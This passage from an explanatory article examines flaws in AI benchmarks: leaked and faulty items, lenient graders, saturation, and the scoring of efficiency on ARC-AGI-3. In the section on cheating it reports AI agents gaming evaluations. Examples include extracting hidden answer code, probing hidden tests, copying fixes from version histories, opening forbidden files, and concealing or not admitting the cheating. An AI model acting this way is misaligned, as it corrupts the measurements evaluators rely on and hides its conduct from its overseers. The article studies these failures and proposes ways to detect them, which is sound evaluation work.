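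A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of this type, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. If the private tasks are of the same type as the public ones, most of them will resemble puzzles the model has practised, so it can do well without having seen any private task.

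The foundation believes that this happened with recent models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its published evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC grids as arrays of whole numbers, each standing for a colour. The foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or explain the colour code, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

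This is strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC material in training, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of generated puzzles. The colour code is public, so the model could have learned it from ordinary web pages and program code. The observation also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score. The foundation had some stake in the conclusion, since it was introducing a replacement for the two tests.

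Whether look-alike training spoils a score depends on the claim. A model that has practised on a million grid puzzles really can solve grid puzzles, in the same way that a student who has done every past paper can do the exam. But the foundation designed the tests to measure how well a system adapts to problems it has not met before, and a score that comes from practice says little about that. The two kinds of exposure should respond differently to three checks:

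| Check | Memorised items | Training on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recite an item | Often succeeds | Fails |
| Use fresh items of the same type | Score falls | Score holds |
| Use a new type of task that needs the same ability | Score falls | Score falls |

A typical private test set is equivalent to the second check, so it doesn't guard against training on look-alike tasks. The foundation therefore advises designers to make private tasks differ in type from anything they publish.

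### Faulty items

An item is faulty if a correct answer can fail or an incorrect one can pass. In programming tests, this often happens because designers reuse material written for another purpose. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug writes tests to check that particular fix, and those tests may reject other correct fixes.

OpenAI looked for such faults in SWE-bench Verified because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported. They concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function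 with a specific name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, which makes about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solver could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within three or four points of that. The slowdown in scores may therefore have been mostly due to the test rather than the models' abilities.

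An audit limited to items that models fail will find faults that lower scores, but it will miss items that models pass only because the grading is too lenient. Correcting the test based on such an audit will therefore almost certainly raise scores.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in its audit because it sells coding models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, points out that Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. OpenAI therefore had little to lose by abandoning the test. But it had built the filtered set itself and reported a leak in its own model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

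In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. By July it had audited that test too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, running its tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed.

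The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the audit. The audit found that, excluding tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, about a quarter of the benchmark had tests or descriptions that should have made the tasks very difficult to solve honestly. A model that could not solve those tasks would score at most 75–77%. The best model exceeded that, so it must have guessed some unstated requirements or known some of the fixes, unless the reviewers were too strict about what counts as broken.

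Faults are also common in tests that experts write from scratch. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* later reported that a corrected version, released on 12 June after human review, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

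Epoch was checking its own product, and OpenAI, whose models take the test, supports the project. But publishing an error rate of 42% is embarrassing for a benchmark's owner, which makes the figure more believable. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same. This is expected if a wrong answer key lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Faulty keys are therefore a bigger problem for claims like "this model can solve 40% of such problems" than for claims that one model is better than another. Leaks are worse for comparisons, because they help only the models that saw the items.

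### Graders that pass poor work

Work can also pass an automated grader when its intended user would reject it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review of the same code, on 18 real tasks from large public software projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). (An agent is a model that can run programs and use other tools over many steps.) METR staff then checked the code for missing functions, tests or documentation, bad formatting and other quality problems, and found that it often worked but could not easily be used as it was.

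METR's follow-up in March 2026 was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI systems, covering 95 tasks and five models. They decided whether they would accept each change into the project, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written it. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%.

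Even on this more generous scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automated ones. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap seemed to be growing by roughly 10 points a year, but the evidence for that trend is weak, and the trend largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available when released.

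Some of the rejected changes did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the automated grader passed them incorrectly. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In those cases the tests correctly measured whether the code worked, but it would be a mistake to read the score as the share of real jobs that a model can finish. METR does not claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standard. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

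The follow-up also seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR had maintainers look at changes that the grader had failed, and they found that it had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 tasks. Several things could explain the difference. With only 27 tasks, the true share could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also judged whether they would accept the code, which is a stricter standard than whether it works. Finally, OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at solutions that models had submitted, most of which were probably wrong.

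### Cheating during the test

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates, such as when it searches a project's version history and finds the future fix for the bug it is supposed to fix. NIST also describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied fixes from version histories.

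Cheating can make an ability impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that isn't allowed in the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

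The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that out of ten attempts at long tasks a model honestly solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts (leaving three successes in six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% success rate that defines the time horizon falls within this range.

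Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated is fair only if it cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

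METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI and two Anthropic models on computer security tasks, and all five cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards, less than half the time did they admit that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models often left the cheating out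 of their written reasoning too. According to AISI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, detection will therefore probably require robust monitoring of what models do.

The most systematic comparison so far comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, give agents difficult assignments and plant an opportunity to cheat in each. In one, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, as part of a tournament that rewards geographic knowledge. The image file's hidden data mentions another file with the exact coordinates. Noticing the mention is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. These are some of the results, as percentages:

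| Agent | Mathematical research | Menial computation | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Overall (ten categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 80 | 45 | 50 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 100 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

These rates measure propensities, which depend heavily on the situation. Gemini 3.8 Flash has almost twice the overall cheating rate of Muse Spark 1.3 but a tenth of its rate in software engineering, so an evaluator who wants to know how much cheating affects a programming test has to look for it in that test. The rate also depends on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases on average with its developer's own harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one.

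The overall figure is rough because its ten categories don't all measure the same thing. One measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion, which is not a rate of cheating. The software category counts a task if any attempt at it involved cheating, while the others count single episodes. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

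One could also reasonably object to the definition, because most of the assignments rely on common sense to make clear that the agent should work alone, and an agent might take a file in its workspace for permitted help. Phan and colleagues reply that people never list every forbidden shortcut, and that an explicit ban would turn the test into one of following instructions. Adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after a reminder to do its own work. At least one agent did understand that the help was not permitted. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

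An evaluator who is measuring capabilities has no reason to tempt the system to cheat, so it makes sense to state what help is allowed and remove what isn't. *BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests a way to detect the use of any shortcuts that remain. It plants a shortcut in the public part of a data-analysis task but not in the held-out part, so an agent that relied on the shortcut does much better on the public part.

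### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer separate them. Even a sound test can become saturated as models improve. This happened to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest section. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

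The two scores are 14 months apart and come from different sets of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 12 of the original tier's 50 problems and removed seven, which left 43. A score of 5% on the original set means two or three solved problems. Even if the best model of 2025 could also have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 15 of 43, or 35%. So the corrections can explain only part of the rise, and most of it must have another cause, presumably better models.

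A saturated test is still useful for showing that a system can do something. GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that it can solve problems of this kind, assuming that no answers leaked. But the test can no longer compare leading systems or show further progress, because each problem is worth 2.3 points and there is little room left for higher scores. Faulty items make a test saturate sooner by lowering the highest achievable score, which may be 84% instead of 100% on SWE-bench Verified.

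Evaluators usually respond by writing harder items. They can also change what they measure, such as how much effort a system needs to succeed.

### Why fixed tests are still worth having

These faults are serious, but people could find them because the test items stay the same. OpenAI could run o3 on the same tasks 64 times and have six engineers review each task. METR could show maintainers code that models had written for those tasks up to a year and a half earlier. Epoch could correct faulty problems in its test and then recalculate older models' scores. A red team's findings are much harder to correct in this way, because the testers would have tried different inputs on another system.

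AI systems have also made audits cheaper, but they do not yet replace human reviewers. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents did. In Epoch's audit, the AI-assisted review first flagged about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of error.

This defence depends on somebody doing the work, which tends to happen late. Companies reported SWE-bench Verified scores for a year and a half before OpenAI audited the benchmark, even though OpenAI says tracking the ability it measures is an important part of its framework for safety decisions. FrontierMath's problems were private, so its errors remained until its owner looked for them. Readers should probably not assume that an unaudited benchmark is sound.

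### A short checking procedure

NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* stresses that evaluators need to look for cheating proactively, and the same goes for the other faults. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Run the official solution to every item through the grader, along with an empty answer and a deliberately wrong one. Repair or drop any item that the grader gets wrong.
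2. Have experts read the items that the best models keep failing, and also a random sample of the answers that passed. Thirty correct passes in a row still leave room for a false-pass rate of almost 10%.
3. Ask the models to recite items, look for successes on items that should be unsolvable, and compare public items with held-out ones. If the claim is about unfamiliar problems, include types of task that nobody has published.
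4. Remove internet access, version histories and stray answer files unless the task needs them, and state in the prompt what help is allowed.
5. Read the full logs of successful attempts, starting with the longest and hardest tasks. Close any loophole and run the affected tasks again.
6. Report the score with cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out. If the three values lead to different conclusions, say that the test did not measure the ability.
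7. Give each corrected version of the test a number, rescore earlier models on it, and stop using it to rank systems once the leaders are closer together than the margin of error.

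## Computing a score for efficiency

When the best systems all pass a test, an evaluator can still compare them by the resources each success required, such as moves, money, generated text or examples. Efficiency also matters on tests that no system has saturated, because a score that ignores the number of attempts gives the same mark to a system that tries every possibility until one works as to a system that reasons its way to the answer.

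### Chollet's argument for measuring efficiency

The best-known case for efficiency scores is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it unlimited training data. Suppose two programs each win 90% of their matches at a new board game, one after 100 practice matches and the other after 100 million. They are equally skilled, but most people would expect the first to adapt better if the rules changed.

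Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. If we leave out the weights he gives to tasks, skill levels and courses of training, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is the relevant information it takes in while learning. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a full solution that the system could not get from the simplest solution to its training examples. A system scores well if it copes with situations its training did not cover, despite starting with little knowledge and learning from little experience.

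Nobody can calculate this number, because Chollet measures each quantity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the solution, and no procedure can find that length in general. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Designers can keep P similar for people and machines by relying only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, and they can keep GD high by making tasks unlike anything public. To control E, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give every system the same few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, a system can gather its own experience, and the score depends on how much of it the system needed.

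### What an ARC-AGI-3 environment is like

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. Twenty-five are public and 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, although most games allow only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes give no advantage. Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order.

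*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces and their reflections move together across a mirror line. The player has to discover, without being told, how the pieces move and that winning means covering all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second mirror line that the player can move.

*ARC-AGI-3* limits its games to basic ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

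The foundation chose to count only actions, a decision it describes as "opinionated". It could instead have scored time, computation, the number of game states explored or the risks taken. Each action shows the player how the game responds, so the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. Counting actions also penalises blind trial and error, and evaluators can do it in the same way for people and machines.

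### From actions to a score

The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It adapts a measure from robot navigation, Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), which Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. Under SPL, a robot that fails to reach its goal scores zero, and one that succeeds scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took. A robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 50%. RHAE counts moves in a game instead of distance, and compares the system with people instead of the shortest possible solution.

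The evaluator first counts a, the number of actions the system took to complete a level. Only moves in the game count, not reasoning, note-taking or calculations. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) specifies that restarting a level also counts as one action, so a system that makes 20 moves, restarts and finishes in 10 more has used 31 actions.

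The next number is h, the human baseline. About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a testing centre in San Francisco. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median as h. This is the third-lowest count if four or five people finished.

The level score is the square of h/a, up to a limit of 115%:

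level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* instead applies the limit of 1.15 to h/a and then squares the result, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which describes the official scorer, and Han and colleagues, who used it, both apply the limit after squaring. The scorer written for *OPINE-World* (2026) also reproduced 1,296 level scores from public scorecards when it applied each card's limit. The printed formula is therefore almost certainly a mistake. When the limit is applied after squaring, a system reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

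A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. This score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final RHAE score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

The foundation also stops a run when the system has used five times the human baseline on a level. Testing an advanced model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the cut-off limits spending on hopeless attempts.

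These rules are recent, so older scores may not be comparable. ARC Prize added squaring and level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, according to its changelog. On 14 April it raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115% and replaced the previous baseline, the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect of the April changes at about half a percentage point.

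### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels, with human baselines of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 actions. A system completes the first four in 10, 30, 20 and 60 actions and fails the last.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
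| 5 | 5 | 50 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 5.50 |

The game score is 5.5/15, or about 37%. This is below the maximum of about 67% set by the levels the system completed, which carry 10 of the 15 units of weight, so the maximum does not change the score.

The same run would look quite different under other scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| RHAE | 37% |
| RHAE without squaring | 47% |
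| RHAE without level weights | 50% |
| Weighted share of levels completed | 67% |
| Plain share of levels completed | 80% |

These numbers are all correct, but someone who reads "37%" as the share of the game that the system can play would badly underestimate the system. It completed four of the five levels and was about as efficient as people on two of them.

### What each rule rewards

RHAE does not count reasoning, so a system can improve its score by thinking for a long time before it moves. This is reasonable if actions are the scarce resource, as they are for a robot that could break something. But two systems with the same score may have used very different amounts of computation.

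RHAE also doesn't account for what a system learned before the test. It measures only part of Chollet's E and relies on the design of the games to account for P. Practice on similar games could therefore raise a system's action efficiency, which is why the foundation made the private games differ from the public ones. Han and colleagues, who tested only on the public games, acknowledge that those games may have been in their models' training data.

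Comparing systems with people makes more sense here than comparing them with the shortest solution. A player who doesn't know the rules has to use some moves to discover them, so only a lucky player could match the shortest solution. Human move counts include this exploration. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games whose designers also use RHAE, reports scores against both human play and the shortest solution, which seems a good way to separate the moves used to learn the rules from poor play.

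The human baseline is a median that leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is more demanding than a median of everyone tested. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level, and many of the people tested would have scored well below that. The previous baseline was stricter still, and ARC Prize dropped it partly because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve.

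Squaring separates systems that are nearly as efficient as people from those that finish but use many more actions. The foundation considered a score of 50% too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. The disadvantage is that very inefficient systems all score close to zero. On a single level, a system that needs eight times the human count scores 1.6%, and one that needs ten times the count scores 1%.

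Scoring each level separately stops long levels from dominating the score. In one public game, people need about 50 actions for level 6 but fewer than five for level 1. If the foundation added up actions over the whole game, five wasted moves on level 6 would count for more than anything that happened on level 1. The weights give later levels more influence because a system can sometimes pass an early one by chance. Random play completes the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

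The limit on level scores keeps a single shortcut from inflating the result. If people need 20 actions and a system finishes in two, the squared ratio is 100, but the system gets only 1.15. ARC Prize allows level scores slightly above 100% so that one weak level doesn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. In the example, a system that reaches the maximum on the first four levels can take 59 actions on level 5, where people need 50, and still score 100% for the game. The extra credit cannot make up for an unfinished level, because the limit on the game score reduces the result for four levels at 1.15 from 77% to 67%.

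These limits also make RHAE uninformative about systems much more efficient than people. *momom2's shortform* complains that RHAE penalizes play below human level and doesn't register play above it, so in practice it is nearly a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human. The complaint is right about high scores. In one of Han and colleagues' runs, the system scored 100 with 7,302 actions where the human baselines total 17,135, and it could have used thousands more without lowering its score. But "yes-or-no" is an exaggeration, because a system that uses 40% more actions than people still gets about half the credit. The baseline is also the median successful player, not the best one.

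The cut-off at five times the human count can lower a system's score substantially, because a system that reaches it can't play later levels. If the system in the example had needed 80 actions on level 2, the cut-off would have stopped it at 75, and it would have scored 1/15, or 7%. Without the cut-off, and with the same play on the other levels, it would have scored 34%. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, but that is true only for the level where the system is stopped, for which it could have earned at most 4%.

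Han and colleagues found signs of this in practice. After noticing that many runs ended at the limits with games unfinished, they raised the limits on both actions and running time, and the score of one basic set-up rose from 47.3 to 51.7. Because they changed both limits together, the result doesn't show how much the action limit contributed.

Systems that fail in different ways can also get the same average score. A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as humans scores 25%, and so does one that matches humans on a quarter of the games but cannot pass the first level of any other. The first system probably needs to explore more efficiently, while the second lacks some ability that most of the games require. Evaluators should therefore report the share of levels completed alongside RHAE.

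### Money

Most companies that use AI systems care more about cost than about the number of moves. Evaluators can plot performance against cost, as ARC Prize does on its leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the same for agents on nine benchmarks. It highlights the agents for which no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. In its first results, having a model do more reasoning often raised the cost without improving accuracy.

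Two axes leave the reader to decide how much accuracy is worth. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed a single number in *Cost-of-Pass*. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the expected cost of a success is

cost of pass = C/R

Suppose a cheap system succeeds on 2% of attempts at $0.05 each, and an expensive one succeeds on 80% at $3 each. If correct answers can be recognised for free, dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives an average cost per success of $2.50 for the cheap system and $3.75 for the expensive one. If checking each answer costs $1, a success costs $1.05/0.02, or $52.50, from the cheap system and $4/0.80, or $5, from the expensive one. The formula without checking costs therefore suits tasks like mathematics with automatic proof checking better than tasks where an expert has to read every answer.

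If a system never succeeds, its cost of pass is infinite, however little each attempt costs. Erol and colleagues handle this by including a human expert among the options, so a model adds economic value only when it produces a correct answer for less than the expert would.

A human reference for cost is harder to define than one for actions. The article *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $1.90 per task, while people received $5 per task. That works out to about $3.60 per solved task for GPT-5.2. But the people also received $115–150 for turning up, and including that fee would make them look far more expensive. Neither the $5 rate nor the total with the fee measures what it would cost to hire someone to do such puzzles all day.

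Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. If a provider halves its price, the same model will look twice as efficient. An evaluator who reports cost should give the date and the prices, and preferably the amount of computation used.

Another option is to set a budget and score only what the system achieves within it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes a prize competition that enforces limits on computation. A fixed budget gives a simple ranking, but the ranking applies only to that budget, and a system that needs slightly more may look incapable.

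### Tokens and examples

Tokens are the pieces of text or images that a language model reads and writes. When the model stays the same, the number of tokens is a better measure of computation than money because it doesn't depend on prices. Han and colleagues compared two ways of showing ARC-AGI-3 games to GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 30.7 million tokens per game with images and 71.9 million with grids of numbers. The RHAE scores were similar, so counting actions alone would have missed most of the difference in computation.

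Token counts are less useful for comparing different models. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Some providers also charge less for input that the model has recently processed, so cost isn't proportional to the number of tokens.

Counting the examples a system needs is closer to Chollet's definition. An evaluator can give a system 1, 2, 4, 8 and more solved examples of a new task and record how many it needs to reach a set accuracy, such as 80%. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the amount of experience. In Atari 100k, a test for systems that learn video games, each system gets 100,000 steps of practice per game, or about two hours of play.

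The count is meaningful only if the task is new to the system. A language model that needs two examples of a translation task may have read millions of translations in training, so the examples may only have shown it which task to do. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so the comparison is imperfect for them too. Evaluators can keep the task private and unusual, but they cannot reliably measure how much a system already knew.

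### Why the time horizon does not measure efficiency

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also compares AI systems with people. It is given in hours, but it does not measure speed. METR timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and used the typical time of a successful attempt as the length of each task. It then ran each model on the tasks and recorded whether it succeeded.

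For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time that people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon (not the human baseline in RHAE), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

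The curve is very similar to the one in item response theory, with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty, except that METR takes the difficulty from human working time.

For a model with a time horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time people need | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
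| 16 hours | 20% |

The same model thus has a "50% horizon" of four hours and an "80% horizon" of about one hour. Readers need to know which one an evaluator is reporting.

The formula doesn't include how long the model worked or what it cost. Suppose one model completes half of the four-hour tasks at ten minutes and $2 per task, while another completes half of them at two days and $400 per task. If they do equally well on the other tasks, they have the same time horizon. The formula uses human time only to label the difficulty of the tasks, whereas RHAE compares human actions with the system's own actions. A larger computing budget can lengthen a model's time horizon by letting it succeed more often, with no penalty for the extra spending. Judging whether a model is economical therefore requires its cost per task as well as its time horizon.

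## Checking what an efficiency score depends on

An efficiency score such as RHAE depends on the system being tested, the harness, the choice of games and the people who set the baseline. An evaluator can find out how much each factor matters by changing it alone and scoring again. Several groups did this with ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and in one case changing only the harness moved a model's score by 80 points.

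### The human baseline

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, with the second-best human player as the baseline, the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the April changes to the scoring, which made the upper-median player the baseline, the best score in the revised table in *ARC-AGI-3* is 0.50%, but it belongs to a different model:

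| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new rules alone can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell. The upper-median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best, so the same moves would score at least as high under the new rules. Rounding doesn't explain the fall either, since 0.26% would round to 0.3%. The foundation must also have changed something else, perhaps the runs, the model settings or the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the day the rules changed.

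The effect of the new baseline looks small only because the scores were close to zero. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 80 actions, and a system needs 60. The system scores (24/60)², or 16%, if the baseline is the second-best player, and (30/60)², or 25%, if it is the upper median. The same change of baseline would raise a score of 0.32% to 0.50%, a difference of only 0.18 percentage points.

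The revision changed nothing on some of the hardest levels. ARC Prize had 13 people try the public game su15. Three finished all nine levels, and nobody else got past level 4. The upper median of three players is the second-best, so the baselines for levels 5 to 9 did not change. Those levels carry 35 of the game's 45 units of weight, so one person's play on each of them sets the standard for 78% of the score. This fits momom2's complaint that the baseline could be close to the best possible play in one game and far from it in another.

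The payment scheme may also have affected the baseline. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions, and asked them to wrap up after about 20 minutes per game. Testers therefore had good reason to try keys quickly instead of stopping to think. Some restarted levels they had already worked out so they could solve them more efficiently, but testers whose pay depended on using few actions would probably have set a tougher baseline.

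### Public, semi-private and private games

ARC Prize divides the 110 games it keeps from the public into a semi-private set and a fully private set of 55 each. It uses the semi-private games to test commercial models through the developers' own servers, so the games could leak, although it requires the developers not to keep the data. It reserves the fully private games for a prize competition, in which entries run without internet access.

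The official leaderboard leaves out all public-set scores. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A high public score may still come from real ability, but readers have to trust whoever reports it.

The sets also differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's documents conflict on which is harder. The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and AI systems. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness, which is consistent with the April description. One model is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that scores from the two sets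 are not interchangeable.

The disagreement matters because ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. If the public games are easier, public scores should be higher, and a shrinking gap could mean that models have learned the semi-private games. The evaluator can't interpret a gap of any size without first knowing whether the public games are actually harder.

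### What the model can remember

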